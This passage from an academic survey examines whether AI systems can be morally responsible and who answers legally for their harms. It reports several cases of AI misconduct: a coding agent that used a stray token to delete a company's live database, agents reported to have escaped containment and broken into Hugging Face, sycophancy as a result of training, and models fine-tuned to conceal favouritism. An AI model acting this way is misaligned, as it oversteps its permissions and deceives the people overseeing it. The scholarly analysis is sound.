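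The lounge shows what such an imbalance could mean for blame. When a resident snaps at a human carer, both are vulnerable. Her resentment can hurt the carer, but the carer may reply that she is being unfair, and she will need the carer's help again tomorrow. Each therefore has a reason to take the other seriously and to get the matter right. The robot can also upset the resident, or drop her tea in her lap, but it would not mind anything she did to it. McGeer holds that blame develops moral skill, but it can do so only if it can affect the one being blamed.

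If the argument required an agent to be exposed to hurt each time it is blamed, it would excuse the powerful. A rich and shameless man has little to fear from his cleaner's reproaches, and people do not blame him any less for that. The argument should require only that an agent *could* be hurt by what others think of it, even if it is not exposed on a given occasion. Large companies are a harder case, since one customer's anger hardly affects them.

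In a footnote, Courtenage suggests how to do without symmetry. The two parties need not feel the same things if something translates one party's moral response into a form the other can react to. A boycott, for example, translates customers' anger into lost sales. The robot's makers could do something similar by withdrawing its permission to enter certain rooms whenever a complaint against it proved justified, and restoring it after a period of good conduct.

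Whether this would make the robot vulnerable depends on what counts as a loss. A boycott works because people in the company want the sales. A robot with a goal that it could pursue only in the lounge would be less able to achieve it once shut out. If that counts as a loss, engineers could build a robot that is vulnerable. If a loss has to be felt, the argument relies on Véliz's premise about sentience and adds little to it about what the machine lacks. The argument still draws attention to the resident, who bears the risk in her dealings with the robot however well it responds to criticism.

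### Agency

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, claims that language models lack something that even the shameless man has, namely a will that could commit itself to anything. His argument has four premises:

1. Only an agent that can bear commitments can be morally responsible.
2. To bear commitments, an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the ability to take its actions as its own.
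3. Agency of this sort amounts to free will in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Systems built on the transformer, the design behind most large language models, have neither the intentionality nor the ability.

Keshet concludes that language models are not fit subjects of moral responsibility because he thinks they have only derived intentionality. Intentionality is the philosophical term for being about something. If a woman thinks there is a dog in the yard, her thought is about a dog, and she is mistaken if the yard is empty. Keshet calls this kind of intentionality intrinsic. A thermometer that shows 22°C seems to be about the temperature only because people read it that way, and when it is wrong it is faulty, not mistaken. Keshet calls this kind derived.

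He supports the fourth premise with an account of how these models work. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token *i* a score *z*ᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*), where the "temperature" *T* controls how evenly the probability is spread. It then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can get a promise on one run and a refusal on the next. Keshet argues that this variation is not choice, because randomness does not make anyone the author of an act. He is surely right, since raising or lowering *T*, even to the point where the likeliest token always wins, would not change whether a model has a will.

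That leaves open whether the process that produces the scores involves anything like commitment, and Keshet's case is weaker here. He says that models learn only to predict text, with no sampling during training. That is true of the first stage, but in reinforcement learning a model generates its own outputs, and training makes the ones rated highly more likely. He also says that for a model trained only on text, tokens have meaning only in relation to other tokens, and that models which also take in images or sound still rely mostly on text. But an AI agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again has at least some interaction with things other than text.

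A deeper problem is that a low-level description of a mechanism may leave out higher-level facts about it. A physiologist could describe everything that happened in the nurse's head when she objected without mentioning a commitment. Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, so he can't exclude models just because their workings are physical or statistical. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causal role. Keshet answers that equivalent inputs and outputs do not show that a system's states mean anything *to it*. But most functionalists also consider what happens between input and output, and Keshet does not say what further fact about the inside of a system would show that its states mean something to it.

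Keshet's premises also make it hard to hold organisations responsible, though he lists institutions among those who remain responsible for what models do. A company's policies get their meaning from the people who write and read them, which looks like derived intentionality. Unless the members' minds count as the company's own, the second premise excludes companies from responsibility along with language models.

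Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, sets consciousness aside and considers only how a system controls itself. Sarma's target is "constitutive optimization", in which maximising an objective determines every internal step and every output, with no other control structure left over. The argument runs as follows:

1. A system that norms can govern must treat some boundaries as categorical, so that no amount of anything else makes up for crossing them.
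2. It must also be able to halt when such a boundary is under threat. Detecting the threat has to trigger the halt directly, without a comparison of expected rewards.
3. A system that does nothing but optimise puts all values on one scale and always takes the highest-scoring option, so it can do neither.
4. Language models that developers train by reinforcement learning from human feedback are systems of this kind.

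In that method, people rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the rankings as a single score, and the first model learns to produce outputs that score well. Sarma argues that if accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will sacrifice it as soon as doing so earns 101 points of user satisfaction, so sycophancy follows from the method itself. A robot built this way would break the television rule if enough snooker fans were eager for it to do so.

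Whether a robot would break a rule to satisfy its user depends on the points assigned to each. If user satisfaction can never exceed 50 points, a penalty of 100 for breaking the rule always outweighs it. But if the robot is unsure whether an action would break the rule, it may still take the risk. A one-in-ten chance of a breach carries an average penalty of only 10 points, so the robot would accept it for 20 points of satisfaction. People also accept small risks of doing serious wrong, for instance whenever they drive. A designer could also have the robot compare its options first on whether they break the rule and use satisfaction only to settle ties. Sarma objects that such rankings hide a threshold at which the system stops pursuing the first value and turns to the second. That objection is fair for accuracy, which comes in degrees, but it does not apply to a yes-or-no matter such as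 whether the robot changed the channel before lunch.

A ranking like this could satisfy the first premise but not the second. Sarma wants a separate alarm because a monitor that works by reasoning relies on the same faculties that may be failing. It would need another monitor to check it, and so on without end. Sarma models the alarm on a watchdog timer, a circuit that resets a frozen computer without diagnosing the fault, except that a genuine agent would have the alarm built in.

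The fourth premise is the most doubtful, and Sarma's defence of human agency shows why. Natural selection optimised humans for fitness too, but Sarma argues that it built mechanisms which now run by their own logic and do not calculate fitness. Training resembles selection in this respect. Rewards shape the model during training, but the finished model normally answers questions without anything computing a reward. It too might contain mechanisms that run by their own logic, conceivably including one that halts.

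Sarma cites jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to drop its refusals, as a sign that it has no real boundaries. But people can also persuade one another to abandon their boundaries. Sarma says that a person who gives way has failed to use a capacity they have, whereas a model that gives way never had one. The lapses themselves don't support this distinction, so it has to rest on facts about the architecture, which the fourth premise was supposed to establish. It is easier to count organisations as responsible under Sarma's conditions than under Keshet's premises, because Sarma's conditions don't depend on what a system is made of and an institution could meet them.

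### Origin

Courtenage rejects the arguments from consciousness and punishment, but he too concludes that today's machines are not responsible. On his account, an agent is responsible if it controls its action, aims at it, and knows what harm will follow. He grants that an intelligent machine seems to meet these conditions about as well as a company does, but argues that the machine has a standing excuse.

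The excuse is covert manipulation, which the philosopher Robert Kane describes as control in which the victims do exactly what they want, but somebody else has planted the wants. Courtenage distinguishes it from merely restricting what someone can do. Suppose X wants Z to suffer and secretly blocks every option of Y's that would spare Z. Y can still be responsible, because Y may really want to hurt Z. If X instead tampers with Y's mind so that Y cannot conceive of doing anything else, Y is not responsible. Courtenage says designers similarly control a machine from within, by deciding what it seeks and how it weighs its options. They have to, because otherwise they could not be sure it would serve their purpose.

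He does not think a machine can escape by acting at random, because its designers chose to include the randomness and set its range. He also does not think it can escape by rewriting its own code, because it would judge each revision by standards that came from the original design.

Founders design companies too, by writing their articles and policies. Courtenage exempts companies from his argument because they are made up of people whose wills nobody designed and who can bring in values the founders never had. He claims that manipulation excuses an agent only when it is total, and that in a company it is partial. A machine's users and engineers do not make its manipulation partial in the same way, because they work on the machine from outside and are not part of it.

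It is less clear how Courtenage exempts people. Nobody chooses their genes or their parents, and people who revise their values must rely on values they already hold. If that regress disqualifies a machine that rewrites itself, it may also disqualify humans, including the members on whom companies depend. Courtenage answers that influence comes in degrees, and that teachers and parents shape a person too weakly to take away the freedom needed for responsibility.

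He concedes that what he said about people also applies to machines. A robot might be free enough to be responsible if its makers told it only to make people happy by being happy itself, and left it to learn how. He does not say how much freedom is enough, and he admits that he does not know how anyone could verify that an artificial entity is responsible.

Language models are hard to place on this scale. Courtenage's usual example is a facial-recognition system with a fixed task, whereas a language model gets much of its outlook from text that strangers wrote for their own purposes, a little as people are shaped by where they grow up. But developers then train the model towards the character they want and, unlike parents, can train it again if they dislike the result.

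Gudmunsen, who thinks responsibility doesn't require consciousness, reaches a similar position on design. On this view, designed systems generally lack the autonomy that responsibility requires, although some special kinds of design might allow it. The most promising course is to let artificial agents evolve. An evolved robot would not have chosen its own values either, but nobody else would have chosen them for it. Philosophers disagree about how much that matters, because some think an agent's history bears on its responsibility and others consider only how the agent works now. The second group can reject the manipulation argument outright, but they then have to say that Y is responsible for hurting Z.

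### What tests of behaviour could and could not settle

No test of behaviour could refute Véliz's main claim, because a zombie by definition behaves just as a person does. Nor could such a test refute Sparrow's claim that responsibility requires suffering, or Keshet's that it requires intrinsic intentionality. But Véliz also predicts that machines will follow stand-ins for morality, such as not making people cry, and will therefore go wrong in cases that nobody foresaw. Her example is vaccinating children, which is right even though it makes them cry. Keshet says that a model may defend keeping promises in one conversation and breaking them in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two. Researchers can test both claims. If a machine did well, each philosopher would lose a supporting argument, but the result would not refute the central premise.

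Sarma holds that observers can establish that a system lacks the alarm but never that it has one. Even establishing its absence requires care because people's boundaries often give way too, though a boundary that reliably gave way at a particular level of incentive would be strong evidence. Tests can also show whether objections deprive a machine of anything it needs for its goals, which is enough for the version of the vulnerability argument that does not require feeling. Manipulation may not show in behavior, since two robots could act identically even if one had its values planted and the other developed them through experience. Training records would be more useful than any conversation, but experimenters could also give copies of one machine different experiences to see how far its design determines what it becomes.

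Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that evidence about a machine alone could never be enough to show that it undertakes a commitment. On this account, undertaking a commitment means holding a position in a practice where others can challenge you, sanction you and stop taking your word, and "no behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion". Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position. If they did, the machine's behavior might not change.

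## The view that people and organisations must answer for machines

Many lawyers and engineers, and some philosophers, think that people and organisations should answer for a machine whatever position it might come to hold among them. For example, suppose the care-home robot brings a resident somebody else's tablets and she ends up in hospital. When the nurse confronts it, it explains how it confused two trays, apologises, and never makes the mistake again. A good robot should respond this way, but its response doesn't settle who owes what to the resident. Her family should still be able to turn to the company that built the robot, the home that put it to work, or perhaps the manager who sent it on the medicine round.

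Some who hold this view think that *only* people and organisations can be responsible for what a machine does. Others think that people and organisations are *always* responsible, but leave open whether the machine might be responsible too. Responsibility can be shared in this way when an employer is liable for a nurse's carelessness and the nurse is still to blame. The usual arguments support the second, weaker claim better than the first.

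### Choice, cost and alibis

The home chose to use the robot instead of keeping a carer on the medicine round. It judged the robot good enough, and it saves the wages. People who create a risk for their own benefit usually owe something to those whom the risk harms. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe two American legal doctrines that fit this principle. Negligent hiring means choosing an agent without reasonable checks, and negligent supervision means failing to monitor or control it reasonably. The home might be liable for negligent hiring if it never tested whether the robot could tell two trays apart, and for negligent supervision if it ignored a near miss last week. Both are faults of whoever delegates the task, so a court can find them without deciding anything about the robot's mind.

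But several parties made choices. The maker sold the robot, the home bought it, and the manager sent it out with the tablets. Gabison and Xian discuss a rule from the economics of law that puts liability on whoever could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost. Users often can't tell whether an AI agent has a defect, and may be unable to fix it if they can, which is a reason to hold the provider liable. But the provider can't anticipate every use, and may refuse to accept a risk it can't quantify. Contracts could divide the risk, but only once legislators and courts have made clear who is liable when there is no contract. In the care home, the maker could probably have added a barcode check at little cost. The home couldn't improve the robot's vision, but it could have kept the robot away from medicines.

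A second argument is that penalties work only on people and organisations. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) summarises the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that society threatens wrongdoers with punishment because most people are rational enough for the threat to keep them in line, and because no other method prevents wrongdoing as efficiently. A robot owns nothing, so whoever funds its account would pay any fine imposed on it. A company that has to pay for the resident's treatment has a reason to redesign the label reader.

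In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026), a computer scientist who shared the 2007 Turing Award, separates three matters often conflated under the name of responsible AI: what a system knows and how it reasons, whether its decisions conform to norms, and who is responsible for the consequences. He wants engineers to build agents with an explicit store of goals, norms and values, so that an inspector could find out whether a car ran a red light because it lacked the rule or because it ranked something else higher. But even a system that did perfectly on the first two matters would leave the third unsettled. People risk their reputation, freedom and quality of life if they break norms, while AI agents do not. Sifakis writes that it makes no sense to put a machine in jail, so responsibility has to go to the developers and organisations that design, deploy and operate it.

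Companies can't be jailed either, so this argument depends mainly on whether the responsible party has something to lose. It therefore resembles the argument from vulnerability, and a designer could meet it in part by giving a machine something to lose. The point about money is harder to answer. A robot could come with a compensation fund, but somebody would have to pay into it, and a large award would deter whoever did. Still, this shows only that people should bear the cost. Employers pay for their employees' negligence, and nobody concludes from this that the employees did nothing wrong.

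Sifakis also objects to describing engineering failures as moral ones. He says that when Tesla's Autopilot failed to recognise a truck and the driver died, the system failed a safety requirement and made no ethical choice. If every unfair result were unethical, one would have to condemn an operating system's process scheduler for dividing processor time unequally. He reserves the term "ethical violation" for decisions to knowingly break a norm. If the robot misread a label, asking whether it is sorry draws attention away from the fault in its label reader.

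The third argument is that blaming the machine gives its makers and operators an alibi. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, objects to saying that an agent "went rogue", because the phrase leaves out how the agent acquired the power to do harm. His example is PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. In April 2026 a coding agent there ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it. The agent found an access token for the firm's cloud account in an unrelated file and used it to erase the volume that stored the live database. The agent's conduct was alarming, but someone had also left a token with deletion rights where the agent could read it.

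Defenders of machine responsibility can reply that blaming a machine need not excuse the company behind it. Under vicarious liability, an employer answers for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even when the employee is also guilty. This is a fair reply as far as the law goes. Outside court, though, an employee who is unfairly blamed can protest, hire a lawyer and tell others what the manager ordered, whereas a company largely decides how its robot talks about its mistakes and could train it to accept blame without protest. Experiments can test whether apologies from machines draw blame away from companies.

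### What the law does with the machine's part

Air Canada came close to blaming its chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a British Columbia tribunal in February 2024. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death, and the chatbot on the airline's website said passengers could claim the bereavement discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page on the site said the airline did not give the discount after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

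The decision settles this dispute but does not bind other courts. The case was also easy, because Air Canada could have found the error by comparing the chatbot's answers with its own web page.

California has gone further by statute. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies when someone sues a person or company that developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. The defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", but may still use other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. If the resident's family sued a care home in Sacramento, the home could not argue in its defence that the robot acted on its own, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the mistake or that the maker was more to blame.

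European law deals with some of those remaining defences. The revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court may presume the defect or the link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. When deciding whether a product was defective, judges must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes.

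Matthias's robot pet, which learned to gallop and ran into a child, would therefore be a fairly ordinary case in Europe today. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not cover the executive who misses a deal because of Matthias's lift, or Moffatt's overpriced ticket. The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make it easier to sue over an AI system on grounds of fault, but has withdrawn it. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and the case for trying again.

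In the United States, the clearest federal statement so far came from Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer protection agency. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, reports his remarks at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. Ferguson said that companies use human-sounding language about AI agents to shield themselves from liability for results they caused. If somebody tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, he said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He also said that "audit trails tell the real story", and that existing law should be tried before Congress writes more.

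These remarks are not a rule, and no court has tested them. But the FTC has opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, as the Associated Press reported in *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). According to Zweifel-Keegan, the investigation reportedly concerns safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data, and incidents where agents operated outside the closed environments meant to contain them. In one such incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

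Ferguson's comparison with a tool fits simple cases best. Nobody told the agent at PocketOS to delete the database, and a tool like a hammer doesn't act on its own. An employee or a dog would be a closer parallel, since the law often holds employers and owners responsible for acts they never ordered. Comparing the agent to a tool places responsibility on the right people but for the wrong reason, so a company could try to avoid responsibility by showing that its instructions were harmless.

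That difference matters most in criminal law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, applies to a person who *intentionally* accesses a computer without permission. If nobody at a company meant its agent to break in, prosecutors may have no one with the required intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing in autumn 2026 that hacking laws are poorly equipped for autonomous agents, although he agrees that agents' actions are not independent of their creators. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that existing American law may not clearly establish who is liable.

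Two proposals in Congress address that uncertainty, though neither is law. Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would remove some obstacles to third parties suing AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would cover the cases that Ferguson's comparison misses. As of 4 December 2026, it was a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Discussion drafts are open to comment before a bill is formally introduced, so the wording may well change.

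### Harms that nobody could foresee

The main objection to this view is that it can be unfair, because a machine that learns may do something that neither its maker nor its operator could have foreseen. Matthias based his idea of a responsibility gap on such cases. Suppose the maker tested the robot on ten thousand trays and the home followed the manual, but the robot still confused two trays because of a combination of lighting, handwriting and past experience that no one had thought of. Blaming the maker would then seem more a way to find someone to pay for the harm than a way to hold someone responsible.

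Part of the answer is that a maker can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing each case of it. Anybody could have predicted that a robot handling medicines would sooner or later hand over the wrong ones, even if nobody could have predicted this particular mix-up. A maker that can foresee the kind of harm can limit the robot's tasks, add a second check or buy insurance. This reply works well for medicines but badly for kinds of harm that nobody has imagined, where the objection needs a different answer.

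Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable no matter how much care they took. This is the ordinary rule for many defective products, and Gabison and Xian report that several legal scholars favour it for AI failures because the systems are opaque. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a model bill for American states that would apply strict liability to catastrophic harms from the most capable models. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. According to the institute's summary, developers could not pass the cost to others by contract or make victims sign away their right to sue, and victims would have six years to sue after discovering the injury.

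The institute argues that strict liability would give developers a strong incentive to make models safe before release. The incentive also affects how hard a company looks for risks, which is one reply to critics who might say that no incentive can make a company prevent what it can't foresee. A company that can escape liability by showing that a harm was unforeseeable has some reason not to investigate too closely, whereas one that must pay regardless has reason to investigate and to keep a poorly understood machine out of places where it could hurt people. The European directive stops short of this because, unless a member state decides otherwise, manufacturers escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The model bill isn't law anywhere, and the harm to a resident given the wrong tablets would fall far below its threshold of catastrophe.

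Strict liability determines who pays, but it doesn't change who is morally to blame. The resident's family may accept the money and still want somebody to say "we did this to her". *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* describes an idea from the philosopher Elinor Mason that might help. Mason, who is mainly interested in unconscious biases, argues that a person can become responsible for an act she did not fully control, or did not know to be wrong, by voluntarily taking responsibility for it. For example, someone who finds that she has been talking over a colleague for years could become answerable for it by taking responsibility instead of saying it was beyond her control. Dennett adds that people who take responsibility even for accidents gain control over what happens and have fewer accidents later.

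The manager of the care home might do the same for the robot, and many families would probably think better of the home for it. But Mason's account doesn't cover this case. She thinks that people can take responsibility only for their own acts, and that their reason to do so comes from valuing a relationship with the other person. Handing over the tablets was the robot's act unless the robot is an instrument of the home, which is the point in dispute. The manager has a relationship with someone who has lived in the home for six years, but a manufacturer on another continent has almost none. Mason also doesn't regard taking responsibility as a duty, so on her account a company that declined would have broken no obligation.

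Gogoshin argues, more radically, that the gap matters less than people fear. In 2021 Gogoshin argued that a reliably well-behaved robot is a responsible agent in the sense that everyday practice requires. In the 2024 paper, Gogoshin uses a stricter sense, in which a responsible agent deserves blame just for having knowingly done wrong. Gogoshin assumes that no machine is responsible in that sense and grants that gaps therefore arise. But free will sceptics deny that even people deserve blame in this sense. If they are right, society has always lived with the gap, and machines have only made it easier to see.

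Gogoshin then reviews the purposes philosophers have given for blame: deterring wrongdoing, developing moral agency, communicating a demand for regard, registering a protest, showing what a wrongdoer now owes, and satisfying the wish for payback. Gogoshin finds that two aims deserve protecting. One is more responsible behaviour, which results in less harm, and the other is that people take responsibility. Neither requires that a machine deserve anything. In Gogoshin's view, the people behind AI and their agendas need watching more than the nature of the machines does.

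The opponents' most forceful objection concerns people's wish for payback. John Danaher, a legal philosopher, worries that the public expects the law to handle this wish and will lose trust in the law if no one can be punished for what a machine does. Gogoshin thinks people should resist the wish, and cites Peter Königs's answer that forward-looking sanctions, such as those meant to prevent a repetition, can satisfy the public's desire for justice. Philosophers can't settle by argument whether they do, because that depends on how the public reacts. If the robot's maker paid compensation, recalled the model and published what had gone wrong, some families would be content, but others would still want a particular person to blame.

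Gogoshin's reply relies heavily on doubt that wrongdoers truly deserve blame, so anyone who believes they do can reject it. But it weakens the common argument that if no machine can be responsible, something valuable is under threat, and the only choices are to make machines responsible or to ban them. Gogoshin points out that this argument must also show that the absence of a culprit causes a real loss, which is hard to show for several of the purposes blame is supposed to serve.

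### Tracing what a machine did to the people who shaped it

Even those who agree that people should answer for machines need a way to decide which people, because a machine often has several makers. For example, one firm trains a model, another adjusts it for care homes, a third builds a robot around it, and the care home writes the robot's daily instructions. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) tested in *Follow the Norm* whether an investigator could trace misconduct back along such a chain.

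The researchers fine-tuned three small open models (LLaMA-3.2-11B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Pixtral-12B) by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. The training material came from the fairness and cheating rules in Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday rules of thumb about how to behave. The researchers trained one version of each model on the rules as written and another on inverted rules that favoured self-interest, which a separate AI model had written. They then gave the fine-tuned versions and the original models dilemmas about secrets between partners and favouritism at work, and asked them to choose an action and give a reason.

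In one case, executives had intervened to favour somebody. The original LLaMA model revealed this, citing transparency and fairness. The version trained on inverted rules said an investigation had found no problems, to protect confidentiality and the company's reputation. Two researchers sorted a sample of the reasons without knowing which version had written them. They classed about 40% of the original LLaMA's reasons as appeals to rules or policy and another 40% as appeals to moral principle. For the version with inverted training, they classed 85% as self-interest. Pixtral also shifted towards self-interest, to about 65% of its reasons, though many of its answers were incoherent. About 70% of Qwen's reasons were still moral after inverted training. The samples were small, with about twenty reasons for each combination of version and instructions.

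The instructions mattered as much as the training. When the researchers told the models to value honesty and fairness, every reason they sampled from LLaMA appealed to moral principle, even from the version with inverted training. When they gave the opposite instructions to the original LLaMA, without extra training, 85% of its reasons were self-interested.

So two different histories produced the same share of self-interested reasons. Suppose the care-home robot conceals the mix-up with the tablets and explains that it wanted to protect the home's good name. The fault might lie with a company that trained it on bad material, or with a manager who told it to put the home's reputation first. The family could not tell which from the robot's explanation. They would need the training records and the instructions in force that day, which is a good reason to take Ferguson's point about audit trails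 seriously.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that words common in the training material were common in the models' answers, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.90. This is weaker evidence of the training's influence than it looks, because the phrases that best distinguished the two kinds of training ranked in roughly the reverse order in the answers. The inverted examples also came from a single AI model and were more than twice as long as the others, so the models may have picked up a style along with a norm. The better evidence is that the models' reasons changed when the researchers changed only the training. An accident investigator has to work back from the outcome, and seldom has a version of the model without the changed training for comparison.

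The paper calls the machine a "proxy actor". The machine gives an account that others can question, and people then use the account to work out which of them is responsible. This suits the view that people must answer for machines, because a machine that explains itself well is useful even though responsibility stays with people. But a fluent account can mislead. Of the answers from the LLaMA version with inverted training, 63% were wrong by the reference norms yet consistent with the rule the model had stated. Nguyen and colleagues warn that such tidy justifications are harder to contest than muddled ones.

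### Legal duties for the machine itself

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) take a position between making machines responsible and treating them as tools. In *Law-Following AI*, they argue that developers should design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. An agent should be loyal to the person it works for, but only within the law, and should refuse an illegal order as a conscientious employee would. They contrast such an agent with an "AI henchman", which would do whatever its principal wanted. The law would place duties directly on the agent, and could do so without granting it rights or full legal personhood. They compare this change to the invention of the corporation as a legal person, which also introduced a new kind of actor into the law.

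Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, calls AI agents de facto subjects of law, because an agent that acts in the world will either comply with the law or violate it, however lawyers classify it. In his example, a founder gives market research to an agent, which then scrapes websites and may break their terms of service. He also notes that recent laws on advanced AI in California and New York already refer to models engaging in conduct that would be a crime if a human did it, such as theft or extortion.

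When a robot breaks a legal duty, any remedy that does any good has to be carried out or paid for by people or organisations. Suppose a statute that applies to robots allows only licensed staff to hand out prescription medicines, and a care-home robot gives some to a resident. The court could fine the robot, but it has no money. The court could order retraining or withdrawal, but the maker or the home would have to carry that out and would bear the loss. It could award damages to the resident, but the maker or the home would have to pay them.

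The duty is more useful before a breach than after one. It gives designers a standard to build to, and a government department a reason to reject an agent that would follow illegal orders. A law-following robot would refuse if the manager told it to falsify the medicine log, and no court would need to be involved. This benefit doesn't depend on whether the robot could deserve punishment.

Placing legal duties on machines could also make it easier to hold people responsible after a breach. Vicarious liability normally requires that the employee committed a wrong. If a robot can't commit a legal wrong because the law places no duties on it, the family has to show that the home or the maker was itself careless, or that the robot was defective. If the robot had a legal duty, breaching it would be the wrong that vicarious liability requires. Such duties might also ease the difficulty with hacking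 laws, if legislators were willing to define a break-in by what the agent was doing and hold its operator responsible without proof of what anyone at the company intended.

Giving machines legal duties also carries a risk. If a court can find that a robot broke the law, a company can again excuse itself by blaming the robot, now with the court's finding as support. Legislators who gave machines duties would therefore be wise to add a rule like California's, so that a machine's breach could count against its operator but never in the operator's favour. Even then, the duty would prevent nothing unless the robot could work out, while doing its job, that the statute applied to the tablets it was carrying.

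## Can a machine represent the norms that govern its actions?

A care home can stop its robot from ever handing out tablets by locking the medicine cabinet and keeping the key away from the robot. The robot then complies with the statute on prescription medicines without holding any information about it. Alternatively, the home can let the robot carry tablets and rely on it to work out who may hand them over. The robot could then break the statute, either by mistake or because it ranked something else higher.

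*On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2018) classifies machines by how they meet an expectation. A machine meets an expectation implicitly if it cannot violate it, and explicitly if it can judge for itself which actions would be violations and uses that judgement to avoid them. The paper's example is a robotic floor cleaner in a house with a toddler and a staircase. If the cleaner cannot reason about toddlers, the maker should label it for use under supervision, and if it pushes a child down the stairs, any blame goes to people such as the developers or the parents. If it can reason about toddlers, the same accident raises the question of whether the cleaner had a good excuse.

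Only explicit compliance supports the view that a machine can be responsible. A locked cabinet removes an option without giving the robot a reason to act on. If a nurse objected that the robot should have stayed away from the medicines, a robot without that rule could not connect her objection to any norm it held. People who think that humans must answer for machines may prefer the lock, because a maker can guarantee that it works, and ordinary product liability applies if it fails.

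Some systems have to represent a norm because people will break it whatever the engineers do. In *Introduction*, an overview of the logic of obligation, McNamara and Prakken mention the rule that borrowers return library books within three weeks. If the library's database could hold only punctual loans, librarians could not record a late one. The database has to store both what ought to happen and what did. Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum call such constraints "ideal but violable".

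Dyrkolbotn and colleagues add a condition that is harder to accept, which is that a machine counts as an explicit ethical agent only if nobody can guarantee that it will always choose an ethical action. If engineers proved that a careful floor-cleaning robot would never push a child, it would lose that status even though nothing inside it had changed. A nurse's grasp of the rules is no weaker because her colleagues can vouch for her. It seems better to ask why the machine never chooses the unethical action. The designers may have removed the option, or the machine may consider it and reject it because of the norm. The reason is difficult to establish from outside, however, and Dyrkolbotn and colleagues wanted a definition that an observer could apply to an opaque system.

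### What a machine would have to store

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define norms much as Bicchieri does, as instructions that enough people in a community follow and demand that others follow. To represent the norm of queuing for coffee, a machine therefore has to register both that people queue and that they expect it of one another. Putting milk in coffee is common but isn't a norm, because nobody demands it.

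Most norms apply only in certain settings. When researchers asked people what one should do in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they named were specific to the scene. A machine therefore has to recognise its setting from the room, the time of day, the event, and who is present in what role. It could identify the setting first and then retrieve the norms for it. Alternatively, each feature could activate its own norm, with a sleeping resident activating one and somebody else's phone another. Together, these norms would usually be the right set for the setting.

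Norms also vary in force. English speakers largely agree on how to rank phrases by strength, from "it is suggested" to "it is required", and from "it is frowned upon" to "it is forbidden". Malle and colleagues represent force as a number from 0 for prohibited, through 0.5 for optional, to 1 for prescribed. A machine needs these degrees to choose between conflicting norms. If a robot must either wake a resident or bring her medicine late, it should break the norm the community holds less strongly.

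Checking every planned action against every norm would take a machine too long, so the norms need some structure. When people looked at a picture of a library and listed the norms that apply there, their answers formed a network, with widely shared norms at the centre and weaker ones at the edge. A robot could compare a request with the small set of duties that apply in its current setting, and ask for clarification if the request matched none of them.

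Finally, a machine must be able to learn and revise norms. People seldom state norms outright, and watching them reveals only part of what they expect. Someone who obeys a prohibition usually does nothing an observer would notice. On a hot beach, people both queue for ice cream and eat it, but only the queuing is a norm. One clue is that people queue even though everyone would rather have the ice cream at once. Malle and colleagues recommend that designers give a machine an initial set of norms and let it update them from instruction, observation, and people's approval or disapproval.

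In *Normative active inference*, Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025) simulate one of these requirements, dependence on context. A self-driving car must decide whether to cross a solid line to make way for an emergency vehicle or stay in its lane until the line becomes dashed. The car has more than one ranking of outcomes and uses the one that fits its estimate of the legal situation. The rule about solid lines therefore stays in the model even when the duty to give way outweighs it. A device that locked the steering at every solid line could not make this exception. But the researchers specified the rankings and the legal situations themselves, so the simulation shows how a machine could use norms without addressing how it could acquire them.

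### Duties that begin with a breach

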